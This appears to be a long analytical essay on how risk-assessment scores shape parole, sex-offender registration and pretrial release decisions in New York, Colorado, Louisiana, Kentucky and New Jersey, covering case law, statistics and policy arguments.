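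Judges occasionally object to the denial of parole itself. New York Appellate Digest's *Denial of Parole Was Irrational, Supreme Court Reversed (Second Dept)* (2018) reports on a man who had murdered a 14-year-old when he was 17. He had since earned three college degrees and scored as low risk on COMPAS, and the Second Department called the board's decision to deny him parole irrational. The court still described judicial review of parole decisions as "narrowly circumscribed".

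That narrow review explains why many refusals stand. In *Matter of Partee v Evans* (2013), a New York trial judge upheld the board's decision to hold a prisoner for another 24 months, finding it within the board's discretion and supported by the record. The judge also rejected his argument that the board had to tell him which programmes would improve his chances. *Partee* came before the departure rule, so it cannot show how much explanation the rule requires. But courts still defer to the board. *Cobaugh* repeats that they will not disturb a decision that meets the statutory requirements, and that the board need not mention every factor or give each one equal weight.

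A 2019 ruling from the New York State Unified Court System dealt with a prisoner's request that the court reconsider its decision upholding his parole denial. He said the court had overlooked his argument under the departure rule, 8002.2(a).

### Registration points and automatic overrides

Sex offenders in New York must register with the state under the Sex Offender Registration Act, usually called SORA. How long they stay registered, and how much the public learns about them, depends on a risk level. The Board of Examiners of Sex Offenders, a separate body from the parole board, recommends a level by completing the Risk Assessment Instrument. This is a points table that anyone can check by hand. Judge Cannataro, in *People v. Green*, a Court of Appeals decision of 28 May 2026, gives the thresholds:

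| Points | Presumptive level | Usual duty to register |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or fewer | 1 | Every year for 20 years |
| More than 70, fewer than 110 | 2 | Every year for life |
| 110 or more | 3 | Every year for life |

The table covers the offence, the offender's record and his circumstances on release. For instance, three or more victims add 30 points, a victim who was a stranger adds 20, and an unsuitable home or job adds 10. The prosecution can ask the judge for points that the examiners left out, but it must give the defendant ten days' notice of the facts it relies on.

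Some facts raise the risk level regardless of the point total. The guidelines confusingly call these rules "overrides", though they are part of the instrument and apply without any official disagreeing with the score. One applies when the offender inflicted serious physical injury. In *People v Howard* (2016), this rule made a defendant with 70 points, the top of level one, a presumptive level three. He argued that this was an upward departure, but the Court of Appeals disagreed because the guidelines produce the result automatically.

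The distinction affects what the prosecution has to show. For an override, it must prove the injury by clear and convincing evidence, as the Third Department held in 2019 (New York State Unified Court System), but it need not argue that the points total understates the risk. The defendant can still ask for a lower level after an override. The New York Appellate Division's *People v Camacho* (2026) confirms that the ordinary departure test then applies in full. Camacho, who had numerous sex offences on his record, failed that test.

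### The three steps of Gillotti

Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) set out that test in *People v Gillotti*. Neil Gillotti, a 19-year-old in the U.S. Air Force, had kept child pornography on his computers. The examiners gave him 55 points, which meant level one, but recommended a departure to level two. The prosecution asked for 30 more points because the images showed at least three children, 20 because the children were strangers to him, and 10 because he now worked at an amusement park. The trial judge agreed, raising his total to 115 and his level to three, and refused to depart downward.

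Abdus-Salaam set out what a court must do when either side wants a level other than the presumptive one:

1. It decides, as a question of law, whether the circumstance is of a kind, or exists to a degree, that the guidelines do not adequately take into account.
2. It decides whether the side that wants the departure has proved that the circumstance exists in this case.
3. If so, it weighs all the aggravating and mitigating factors and decides whether a departure is needed to avoid overstating or understating the person's dangerousness and risk of reoffending.

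Passing the first two steps permits a departure without guaranteeing one.

At the second step, SORA requires the prosecution to prove an aggravating circumstance by clear and convincing evidence, while a defendant must prove a mitigating one only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Some appeal courts had held both sides to the higher standard to be even-handed, and Abdus-Salaam conceded that this was not entirely unreasonable. But the statute gave no standard for defendants, and a preponderance is normal in civil cases. She also thought the legislature had placed an unusually high burden on the prosecution to protect people from excessive monitoring and stigma, and that imposing the same burden on defendants would have defeated that purpose.

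The old standard of proof stayed in use for years. In *People v Anthony* (2023), the New York Court of Appeals described a hearing judge who had still required clear and convincing evidence from a defendant. The lower standard did not change Gillotti's own result. In *People v. Gillotti*, the New York Appellate Division reconsidered his case under that standard and again affirmed level three.

The judges in *Gillotti* also disagreed about how well a departure can correct an excessive score. Judge Smith, in partial dissent, pointed out that the points for victims who were strangers and for having three or more victims add 50 to the score in almost every child pornography case, and that someone with three pictures gets the same 30 points for number of victims as someone with 3,000. He would have let judges follow the examiners' practice of leaving those points out. The majority held that judges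 must apply the table as written, but told them to take particular care in such cases to consider whether the total was excessive.

His objection is strong, because the majority's approach makes each defendant argue against a flaw the court already knows about. Some defendants do succeed. New York Appellate Digest (2020) describes *People v Gonzalez*, in which an appeal court lowered a child pornography offender from level two to level one. An independent psychologist had found no compulsion likely to make him reoffend. He also had a long work history and many character references, and had offended for only a short period.

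### A departure request worked through

Hikeem Green held two young women captive in 2012, raped them and forced them into prostitution. The examiners scored him at 130 points. The judge reduced the score to 115, which was still level three. An appeals court ordered a new hearing because the prosecution had not given proper notice of its grounds for some of the points. By then Green had been out of prison for three and a half years. He had become a truck driver, bought his own truck and started a freight business, and he asked for level one, citing his work and his family's support.

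The first step raised a question that *Anthony* had left open. The instrument adds ten points for an unsuitable home or job. Green had received none, so the prosecution argued that the instrument had already credited him for his suitable home and job. Cannataro held that a score of zero does not necessarily account for them fully. A steady job or a supportive home can reduce risk to a degree that the instrument does not capture, and relatives who live elsewhere offer a kind of support that it does not cover.

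Green lost at the second step. He had submitted brief letters from four relatives and a former landlord, along with research on employment and reoffending. The Appellate Division found that he had not shown how his support system would make him less likely to reoffend. The Court of Appeals found no abuse of discretion, so he stayed at level three and his case never reached the weighing in the third step.

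The court read the Appellate Division's decision generously. The Appellate Division had also written that the guidelines "adequately" accounted for his job and family, which sounds like a mistake at the first step, but Cannataro treated it as a finding about proof. He advised lower courts to say which step they have reached. The trial judge had not explained refusing the departure, although the appeal courts considered the record sufficient to decide the issue.

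Three of the seven judges agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Judge Garcia warned that prisoners could now seek a lower level because of a job they might never start or a family that might lose interest. An offender can ask for a reduction every year, while the prosecution generally cannot have a level raised when such plans fall through. Cannataro replied that judges can take this into account when weighing the factors. Garcia has a point about the imbalance, but it supports giving untested plans little weight better than it supports ignoring them, since the instrument itself adds points for a planned home or job that looks unsuitable.

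On the same day, the judges applied similar logic in the prosecution's favour. In the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Townsend*, the defendant had 65 points and a presumptive level of one. He had received the maximum of 30 points for prior crimes, which any one of three earlier convictions would have earned on its own. He had also reoffended after eight months at liberty, but received the same 10 points as anyone who reoffends within three years. The court unanimously upheld a departure to level two because the points had reached their maximum without reflecting his whole record.

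### Why the two hearings differ

From the start, the registration hearing gives the person assessed more ways to contest the score than the parole interview does. The table is public, so a lawyer can contest each entry, and defence counsel routinely do. A defendant can even challenge the instrument itself. In *People v McFarland*, decided by Justice Conviser (2010), a man asked the court to use the Static-99, another risk tool, in place of the state's. Cobaugh had a law firm too, but Rosado's account of the parole interview mentions it only when the commissioners asked how she had met her lawyers.

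The state's burden of proof also matters. In the New York Appellate Division's *People v Washington* (2026), a trial judge proposed a higher level than either the examiners or the prosecution wanted. He adjourned the hearing so that the defendant could respond, then imposed level two. The appeal court found no clear and convincing evidence of an aggravating factor that the guidelines had missed. It lowered the level to one itself, without another hearing, but nearly three years had passed since the first order.

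A prisoner seeking parole gets neither of these protections. The state does not have to prove that he is dangerous, and a court that finds the board's reasons inadequate returns the decision to the board. More lawyers at parole interviews might produce better records and help more petitions succeed, but *Cobaugh* suggests that a successful petition would often lead only to another interview.

Besides procedure, the difference also reflects what each decision-maker must consider. A registration judge must decide how dangerous the person is, which is the question the instrument addresses. A parole board must also weigh the crime itself, although it may not refuse parole solely because the offence was serious.

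New York's *Senate Bill S1861*, from 2025, would make the risk assessment "presumptive evidence" of a prisoner's risk of reoffending and require the board to explain any override in detail. Another 2025 proposal on the New York State Senate's website would have the board consider matters such as a prisoner's institutional record only if the assessment did not already account for them. This proposal keeps the tests about the welfare of society and the seriousness of the crime, so the board could still accept a low score but refuse release.

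## Colorado and Louisiana: a score the parole board may reject and one it cannot

Colorado's parole board gets a computed recommendation for most of the prisoners it considers. In the year to June 2023, its members rejected almost half of the recommendations to release. Since August 2024, Louisiana's board has not been allowed to parole anyone whom the state's risk tool rates as a moderate or high risk, and in practice those prisoners do not get a hearing either.

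### How Colorado combines risk and readiness

Colorado law required the state's Division of Criminal Justice to develop a guideline instrument for the parole board. According to *Analysis of Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions* (Ford, 2025), software uses eight items to assign each prisoner one of five risk levels, from very low to very high, and five other items to rate readiness for parole as low, medium or high. The ratings form a grid of fifteen cells, each with a recommendation to release the prisoner or to "defer", which means refusing parole until the next hearing or the mandatory release date.

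The risk level starts from the Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Scale, a statistical model that predicts whether someone will have an arrest, felony filing or technical violation of supervision rules within five years of release. Given one released prisoner who had such an event and one who did not, the scale would rank the first as riskier about three times in four. The Colorado State Board of Parole's *Annual Report* (2025) calls the scale static because a score is unlikely to change except to go up. The readiness level starts from a separate assessment of needs linked to reoffending.

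The grid is a policy choice. A state commission selected the thirteen items, and the advice does not come from data on who succeeded after release. The instrument recommends release for very-low-risk prisoners even if their readiness is low, and deferral for very-high-risk prisoners even if their readiness is high. It gives no advice on people the state classes as sex offenders.

One board member usually conducts the hearing, and a second must agree with the decision. Members see the recommendation and the rating on each item as soon as they open the electronic hearing record. A member who departs from the recommendation in either direction must record the reasons. Colorado law calls the recommendation advisory, though the duty to give reasons makes it slightly stronger than that. Colorado does not restrict the board to a fixed list of reasons for departing, as Michigan does for prisoners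 with high scores.

### Eleven years of agreement

The table shows how often the board followed the advice in regular hearings. Ford's figures, the latest published in November 2025, exclude sex offenders and the few cases in which members bypassed the instrument.

| Year to June | Advice to release | Board released | Overall agreement | Release advice rejected | Deferral advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
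| 2013 | 53.6% | 39.2% | 69.3% | 42% | 18% |
| 2015 | 51.5% | 32.5% | 72.6% | 45% | 9% |
| 2018 | 50.4% | 41.2% | 73.0% | 36% | 18% |
| 2020 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 73.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 2021 | 57.1% | 55.6% | 70.3% | 27% | 33% |
| 2022 | 54.2% | 39.3% | 70.6% | 41% | 16% |
| 2023 | 55.4% | 33.3% | 69.5% | 47% | 10% |

For 2023, Ford counts 934 deferrals among 1,967 people recommended for release, and 151 releases among 1,586 recommended for deferral. The last two columns for earlier years are calculated from his totals. The disagreement rate is the sum of the two kinds of departure, and the gap between recommended and actual releases is the difference between them.

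The board agreed with the instrument about as often overall, but it went from releasing slightly more people than the instrument recommended in 2020 to releasing far fewer three years later. The instrument's recommendations stayed much the same, so the board's own policy probably explains the change better than the score does. The pandemic explains only part of the change, because the release rate had already reached 49.6 per cent in the year to June 2019. The mix of prisoners may also have changed in ways that the thirteen items do not record.

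The full board reviews cases that individual members refer to it, along with some others. In 2023 it agreed with the advice 69.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as individual members did, but it released 68 per cent of the people it considered, about twice the individual members' rate.

Agreement rates like these do not measure deference. A board that ignored the advice and deferred parole for two thirds of prisoners at random would still have agreed with it in about 48 per cent of cases. The actual figure was 69.5 per cent, but members may have been reacting to the same criminal records and treatment histories that produced the advice. The bypassed cases can't show what members would decide without the advice, since half of them involved prisoners within three months of mandatory release.

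### What Colorado's board puts in its reasons

When board members refused parole despite advice to release the prisoner, they most often cited the severity of the crime or behaviour that suggested a danger to the public, such as violence in prison. They also cited untreated problems, weak parole plans, a lack of accountability and too little time served. Almost half of these prisoners, 446, were low or very low risk and at least moderately ready for parole. When members released someone against the advice, they most often cited a thorough parole plan or completed treatment.

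Ford warns against using the recommendation as a standard for judging the board. The instrument leaves out several things that board members consider, including recent misconduct in prison and performance on earlier supervision. In the 2017 fiscal year, the board proposed adding such factors, but the project has been on hold since May 2021. Until it resumes, some departures from the recommendation will reflect known gaps in the instrument.

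The duty to give reasons also doesn't guarantee an interview. Members may decide some applications from the file alone, which can speed up release, and most of the prisoners concerned qualify because their risk is medium or lower. These file reviews grew from 2.8 per cent of regular hearings in 2014 to 19 per cent in 2023. Of the 655 file reviews with a recommendation in 2023, 333 ended in deferral without an interview, although 260 of the 333 prisoners were close to mandatory release.

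Colorado's parole board and corrections department have unusually wide control over how long people stay in prison, according to Gaes and Laskorunsky's *Factors Affecting Colorado Parole Release Decisions*. A bill before the Colorado General Assembly (2025) would have used the risk score to create a presumption of parole for certain low-risk and very-low-risk prisoners once they became eligible.

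### What Louisiana built TIGER to do

Louisiana's tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant under an initiative to help states reduce prison populations. In April 2025, ProPublica published an investigation of it with Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom. Keith Nordyke, one of the tool's creators, told the reporters that prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk more addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

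LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a promotional article, also presents TIGER as a guide to who should get parole, a use that began in 2018. The previous tool asked 13 questions, rated most prisoners as medium risk and was 62 per cent accurate. Ed Shihadeh, who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that almost nobody got out as a result. The two wanted a better tool to help the board identify people it could safely release. The 2024 law uses TIGER to stop the board from considering prisoners whom the tool does not identify as safe to release.

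LSU claims that TIGER is at least 80 per cent accurate, based on 15 years of data about more than 100,000 released prisoners. If "accurate" means the share of predictions that are correct, up to one in five is wrong. The figure does not show how many of those errors involve people who would have stayed out of trouble.

According to ProPublica, TIGER's inputs include:

- the crimes a person committed;
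- work history;
- age at first arrest;
- marijuana convictions;
- earlier parole revocations.

A prisoner cannot change any of these factors, and the risk score does not count what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, also objected that counting work history penalizes people from poor areas, and that counting drug convictions penalizes Black people, who use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested more often.

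Colorado's risk scale is static too. But its board also sees a readiness rating and yearly assessments that can improve with treatment, and it may release a high-risk prisoner because of them.

### Where the hearing disappears

Louisiana passed two parole laws in 2024. One, described in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for most offences committed on or after 1 August that year. The other, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), also known as Act 11, applies to people who can still seek parole for earlier crimes. It requires a unanimous vote of the panel and says that the board may grant parole only if the prisoner:

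- has no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before his eligibility date, up from 12;
- has completed 100 hours of pre-release programming, if his prison offers it;
- has completed substance abuse treatment, where applicable;
- has completed a literacy, basic education or job skills programme, or earned a high school equivalency certificate;
- has a low-risk rating from a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved.

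Most of the conditions on this list are older than the act. Previously, a prisoner who met them could get parole with two votes from a three-member panel, while others generally needed all three. A moderate risk rating therefore made parole harder to get than a low one did, but did not rule it out. Under the act, a prisoner must meet the conditions to get parole.

Act 11 limits when the board may grant parole but does not bar it from holding a hearing. Prisoners who don't qualify lose the chance of a hearing earlier, when the corrections department screens them for eligibility. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), prisoners must meet the department's requirements, including the risk threshold, before the board may schedule their hearings. The board's policy *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) states that the board has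 no authority over when someone becomes eligible.

The screening denies a prisoner even the chance to show a board member that something in his record is wrong. It also treats the score more strictly than misconduct. Under the board's policy on *Parole Decisions* (2024), someone with a major infraction can be considered again after 36 months without a disciplinary report. Someone with a moderate score based on old convictions can't become eligible by waiting, because the score doesn't change with time.

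### Calvin Alexander's cancelled hearing

Calvin Alexander was 70 and nearly blind, and he used a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and had a parole hearing in September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. His daughter had prepared a room for him in her New Orleans home.

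Two months before Alexander's hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. ProPublica reports that earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score. Alexander had once violated his parole for a 1994 drug possession conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. He said officials told him he could do nothing to change the result. None of the inputs ProPublica lists covers his eyesight, his wheelchair or the courses he took.

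The reporters compare him with Alonzo Allen, who had a similar criminal history and the same moderate rating. Allen was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences. His parole had been revoked twice before, and he had been written up in prison for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. At his hearing in 2021, the warden praised his work on his addictions and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was driving trucks and had not violated his parole.

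Allen got to present the warden's evidence to people who could act on it, and Alexander did not. Allen's success does not prove that his score was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. It also does not show that Alexander would have won, because some board members refused everyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it.

About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half of Louisiana's prison population, have moderate or high scores, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large groups of prisoners from parole.

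### The state's reasons and what has followed

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a Senate committee that unrealistic applications were delaying those of more deserving prisoners. This is hard to accept, because the board's own figures show that it heard 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Governor Jeff Landry objected to early release more broadly, blaming it for violent crime and calling it insulting to victims. The board's 2025 report says the changes reserve parole for people who can clearly demonstrate rehabilitation, good conduct and a low risk of reoffending. Alexander had evidence of the first two, but his score prevented him from presenting it.

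Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that 185 people were paroled in Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the earlier grant rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 340 releases, so the board also granted parole less often to prisoners who got a hearing.

The score rule can't explain most of the fall. Releases dropped from 32 a month in 2023 to about six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. But the board's report shows only 71 grants in all of 2024, which is also about six a month, so the decline seems to have started before August. In 2025, the first full year under the rule, grants rose to 114. Landry's appointees, who now hold five of the seven seats, probably account for some of the earlier fall. The board's director points out that reforms in 2017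 had already released many of the easier cases.

The bar on parole often delays release without preventing it, because many prisoners still leave early under the state's rules on credit for good behaviour. In 2025 the board began individually reviewing prisoners whose scores bar them from parole but who are due for this mandatory release. It decides what supervision they need after the law has already set when they will leave.

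The law's constitutionality still appears unsettled. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the law may retroactively increase punishment, which the U.S. Constitution forbids, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. The state could answer that parole was never guaranteed, but that answer is weaker for someone like Alexander, who went from an uncertain chance of parole to none because of facts he cannot change.

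Disputes about eligibility can at least go to court. In *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden*, the Louisiana Supreme Court transferred one such case to the 19th Judicial District Court. A judge there might correct a false entry, but presumably could not waive the low-risk requirement, which the board cannot waive either. Act 11 gives new appeal rights only to victims' representatives, prosecutors and the attorney general, who may challenge a parole order if the board failed to notify them properly.

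### The case for binding the board

Colorado's figures are the best argument for a binding score. The instrument's recommendations were much the same in 2020 and 2023, yet a prisoner's chance of release in a regular hearing fell from 56.5 to 33.3 per cent. A binding score would have prevented most of that change. It would also stop a lenient board from releasing a dangerous person because he interviewed well.

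Louisiana's rule achieves only part of this, because it requires the board to refuse high scorers but not to release low scorers. Ray Soileau passed the screening but was denied parole at his hearing in August 2025. His mother, whom he had assaulted, and the assistant police chief of the department that had arrested him both asked the board to release him. Four of the five members agreed, but one refused, so Soileau must wait five years to apply again. The vote in his case had to be unanimous even under the old law, because his crime involved a police officer, but the new law requires unanimity for everyone. A prisoner's chances still depend on which members hear his case. Verite News found that two of Landry's appointees voted for release in only about 21 per cent of cases, while the board's chair did so nearly twice as often.

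There is also little sign that the old board was reckless. People released on parole had a five-year recidivism rate of 22.2 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for those who left at the end of their sentences. The board chose people it expected to succeed, so the gap does not prove that parole reduced reoffending. The figures also don't separate out moderate-risk prisoners like Allen. The state could help settle the question by publishing how often the moderate-risk people paroled before August 2024 returned to prison.

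Without that evidence, excluding everyone above a threshold seems hard to justify. A score can predict that about 40 people in a group of 100 will reoffend, but not which 40. Board members may not be able to identify them reliably at a hearing either, but they can consider evidence that the score leaves out. Louisiana could have presumed refusal for moderate and high scorers and required written reasons for any exception. If the caseload was the problem, members could have screened applications on paper, as Colorado's do, and interviewed the most promising applicants.

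The board expects more prisoners to seek commutation, which shortens a sentence, now that fewer can seek parole. Applicants list the programmes they have completed and submit their disciplinary records and plans for housing and work, which is much of what Alexander would have presented at his hearing. The board can recommend a commutation if at least four members vote for it, but the governor, who signed the law that cancelled Alexander's hearing, makes the final decision.

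## Kentucky and New Jersey: judges and pretrial release recommendations

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kentucky and New Jersey give the judge a computed recommendation, which the judge can reject by stating a reason. Kentucky's legislature used the recommendation to discourage cash bail, and judges followed it for a while, then gradually moved back towards their earlier practices. New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail in 2017, so its judges mostly choose among levels of supervision, with detention also an option when a prosecutor asks for it.

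Both states produce release recommendations in two steps. An instrument scores the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. A separate rule, often a grid or "matrix", then turns the scores, sometimes combined with the current charge, into a recommended form of release. Researchers can check the scores against what released defendants did. The matrix is a policy choice about how much risk to accept, like Colorado's parole grid.

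### One defendant in New Jersey's matrix

New Jersey uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula that a private foundation developed and published. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2017, the PSA uses nine factors, including age, earlier convictions, missed court dates and any pending charge. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity, and adds a flag if the risk of violence is elevated.

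The second step is a twelve-stage procedure in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). Police arrest Moss, an invented defendant aged 30, for stealing tools from a building site. The theft is an indictable crime, roughly a felony. He already has one case pending, one indictable conviction and one conviction for a lesser "disorderly persons" offence. He has never missed a court date or gone to jail. He scores 3 for failure to appear and 4 for new criminal activity, with no flag.

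After stage 1 produces the scores, stages 2 to 8 check for reasons to recommend against release regardless of the grid. These include a charge that carries life imprisonment, certain gun charges, a score of 6 on either scale, a violence flag combined with a violent charge, and crimes such as escape or first-degree robbery. None applies to Moss. At stage 9, the grid converts his scores of 3 and 4 into a recommendation of release at monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one meeting with pretrial staff each month. Moss remains at level 2 after stages 10 and 11, which raise the level for certain violent crimes and weapons charges, and stage 12, which checks whether the law allows detention for his charge.

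| Change to Moss's case | Deciding stage | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Release at level 2 |
| He is charged with having a handgun without a permit | 11 | Release at level 3, with a call and a meeting every other week |
| He is charged with having an assault firearm | 3 | No release |
| He had two earlier arrests pending instead of one | 8 | No release |
| He had two pending, but the new charge is a disorderly persons offence without domestic violence | 12 | Release at level 3 |

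Moss scores 3 and 4 in every row. The differences come from rules that the state's judiciary wrote and has changed in response to events. In May 2017 the New Jersey Supreme Court made the matrix stricter for some gun charges and for people repeatedly arrested while on release, because it was concerned that the PSA understated the danger.

The score also matters before a judge sets conditions. MDRC, a research organisation, notes that police use the PSA when deciding whether to seek a complaint-warrant, which sends the person to jail for up to about two days, or issue a summons and release them. Only people charged on a warrant can face detention or monitoring under the 2017 system.

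### What Kentucky's law asked of judges

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. From March 2011 to July 2013, the state used a scale of 0 to 24 points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk.

Under Kentucky's House Bill 463, passed in 2011, defendants at low or moderate risk should go free without cash bail, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a *Kentucky Law Journal* piece. A judge could always override that recommendation but had to give a reason. This requirement is close to the one for Colorado's parole board and much weaker than Michigan's, which allows only listed reasons for keeping a high scorer in prison. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky's judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

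The main study of the reform is *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* by Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised Louisiana's TIGER tool. It compares bail decisions before and after the law, using data from more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept reported that the share of defendants released without bail rose by 13 percentage points, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told the publication that judges often disregarded Kentucky's risk assessment tool.

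A rise in release without bail also overstates the increase in people released, because some defendants would have paid bail and left jail anyway. For them, the law changed only what they paid. Stevenson found a large change in the kind of bail judges set but only a small increase in release, along with more missed court dates and more crime before trial. The law therefore did some harm while achieving much less than its supporters expected.

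Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal group, also found that judges varied widely in how they used the tool. The society's summary, *Roadblock to Reform*, blames the politics of choosing and keeping judges. A judge who must face voters has reason to fear releasing someone who then commits a notorious crime, while detaining someone who would have behaved well at home goes unnoticed. But this pressure existed before 2011 too, so it explains why judges resisted the law better than why they first followed it and then stopped.

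### Separating the judge from the defendant's race

A 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that this happened because judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

A statewide racial gap in how often judges follow the recommendation does not prove that individual judges treat Black and white defendants differently. Suppose Judge A follows the recommendation in 80 per cent of cases and Judge B in 40 per cent, whatever the defendant's race. Judge A sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and Judge B sees 50 of each. Together they follow the recommendation for 66 per cent of the white defendants and 47 per cent of the Black ones, only because a larger share of the white defendants appear before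 Judge A.

Albright separated the two causes by comparing decisions that the same judge made in the same period about defendants with similar scores, and found that both mattered. Judges in whiter counties responded more to the new recommendation, which helped white defendants across the state. Individual judges also overrode it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges may know things about a case that are missing from the data, and some of those things could differ by race, but the comparison rules out geography as the only explanation for the gap.

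This is the selective acceptance of scores that Green described. The law allowed it by letting judges depart from the recommendation for any stated reason. Making the recommendation binding would have removed the gap within the moderate band, but it would also have forced judges to release every defendant in that band, including any they had good grounds to hold.

### Recommendations as cover

Albright later examined whether the recommendation changes judges' decisions apart from the score. Judges usually receive both together, so a judge who releases a low-risk defendant may be responding to either. Kentucky's law made it possible to separate the two effects because, as Albright explains, the recommendations changed while the predictions given to judges stayed the same.

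Both before and after the law, judges saw a defendant with 13 points labeled moderate risk and one with 14 points labeled high risk. After the law, only the defendant with 13 points came with a recommendation to release without cash bail. If judges then became more lenient towards that defendant relative to the other, the "moderate" label cannot be the reason, because judges had seen it before the law and only the recommendation was new.

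Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in such marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have released 30 of 100 similar defendants without cash bail, they would have released about 39 to 42 with a lenient recommendation. The estimate is still large, though lower than the 50 per cent reported in an earlier version of the paper.

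This measures deference directly, which agreement rates cannot do. It also shows that low agreement does not mean low deference, since Kentucky's judges rejected many recommendations but the recommendations still influenced their decisions.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the release followed official advice, which Albright calls "cover". Green worried that agencies would use human oversight to pass blame down to front-line officials, but here an official can pass some of it back to the instrument. The defendant benefits, at least when the advice is to release. Advice to detain could presumably give cover as well, and a judge who already fears bad publicity needs less persuading to detain.

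The results are consistent with this account but do not settle it. A judge might also follow a recommendation because she takes it as a sign of what the legislature wants, or because she has little time to write a reason for departing from it. The account also does not easily explain why the effect faded, as Stevenson found, since the recommendation should have given judges as much cover in 2016 as in 2011. Perhaps judges learned that nobody checked their reasons and that departing from recommendations had few consequences for them. Albright's data end in 2013, when Kentucky also replaced the points table, so the two findings describe partly different periods.

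Albright reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, so Black defendants benefited less from any protection the recommendations offered.

### Kentucky's release without a judge

Kentucky went further between 2013 and 2017 with a programme called Administrative Release, which Albright (2025) describes in a separate paper as automatic. Judges had previously made every bail decision, but defendants who met the programme's criteria were now released without a judge's decision.

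Kentucky's rule made release the default for these defendants, where the state had previously only recommended it, and removed the judge's decision. Louisiana also took a decision away from its parole board, but only to refuse people release. Eligible defendants in Kentucky did not need a hearing because they were already being released, and other defendants could still ask a judge. The risk of error fell mainly on the public and on the courts, which had to pursue people who failed to appear.

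The automatic rule also stopped judges from drifting back to old habits, which had undone much of HB 463, because they no longer decided the cases it covered. For a legislature that wants a particular result for a clearly defined group, this seems a better design than requiring reasons that no one reads, though the legislature must be confident in how it defines the group. Albright's two 2025 papers still rely on decisions from 2011 to 2017, so they don't show how Kentucky's judges treat recommendations now.

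### What a New Jersey judge must explain

New Jersey law presumes release before trial. A judge may jail a defendant before trial only if the prosecutor files a motion and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that no release conditions would reasonably ensure that the defendant comes to court, does not endanger others and does not obstruct the case. The law presumes detention only for murder and crimes punishable by life imprisonment. Even when the recommendation is "no release recommended," the judge must release the defendant if the prosecutor files no motion.

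The judge considers the recommendation along with other factors, including the charge, the strength of the evidence and the defendant's history. Under section 2A:162-23(a)(2) of the New Jersey statutes, a judge who sets release terms contrary to the recommendation must explain why in the release order. The section does not limit the acceptable reasons.

Defendants have a lawyer from the first appearance, and both sides see the PSA and can argue about it. A detained defendant has an expedited appeal as of right, although the appeal court asks only whether the judge abused her discretion. This is much more than a Michigan prisoner gets after a parole denial. The hearing is still quick, and the state Supreme Court has held that prosecutors do not have to call a live witness at every hearing.

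Lawyers can also prompt departures from the recommendations, so a judge who appears to be overriding the matrix on her own may be agreeing to a prosecutor's request. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, a study of randomly selected hearings in two New Jersey courts, tracked prosecutors' requests to change the recommended monitoring level and whether judges adopted them. It also recorded whether judges told defendants their scores and conditions.

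### Travis, Mercedes and the recommendation as evidence

Hassan Travis received the lowest possible score, 1 out of 6, on both PSA scales. He had no convictions and had turned himself in. But he was accused of a first-degree robbery in which the robber fired at a victim, and the matrix recommends against release for that charge regardless of score. The judge detained him for several reasons, including the recommendation.

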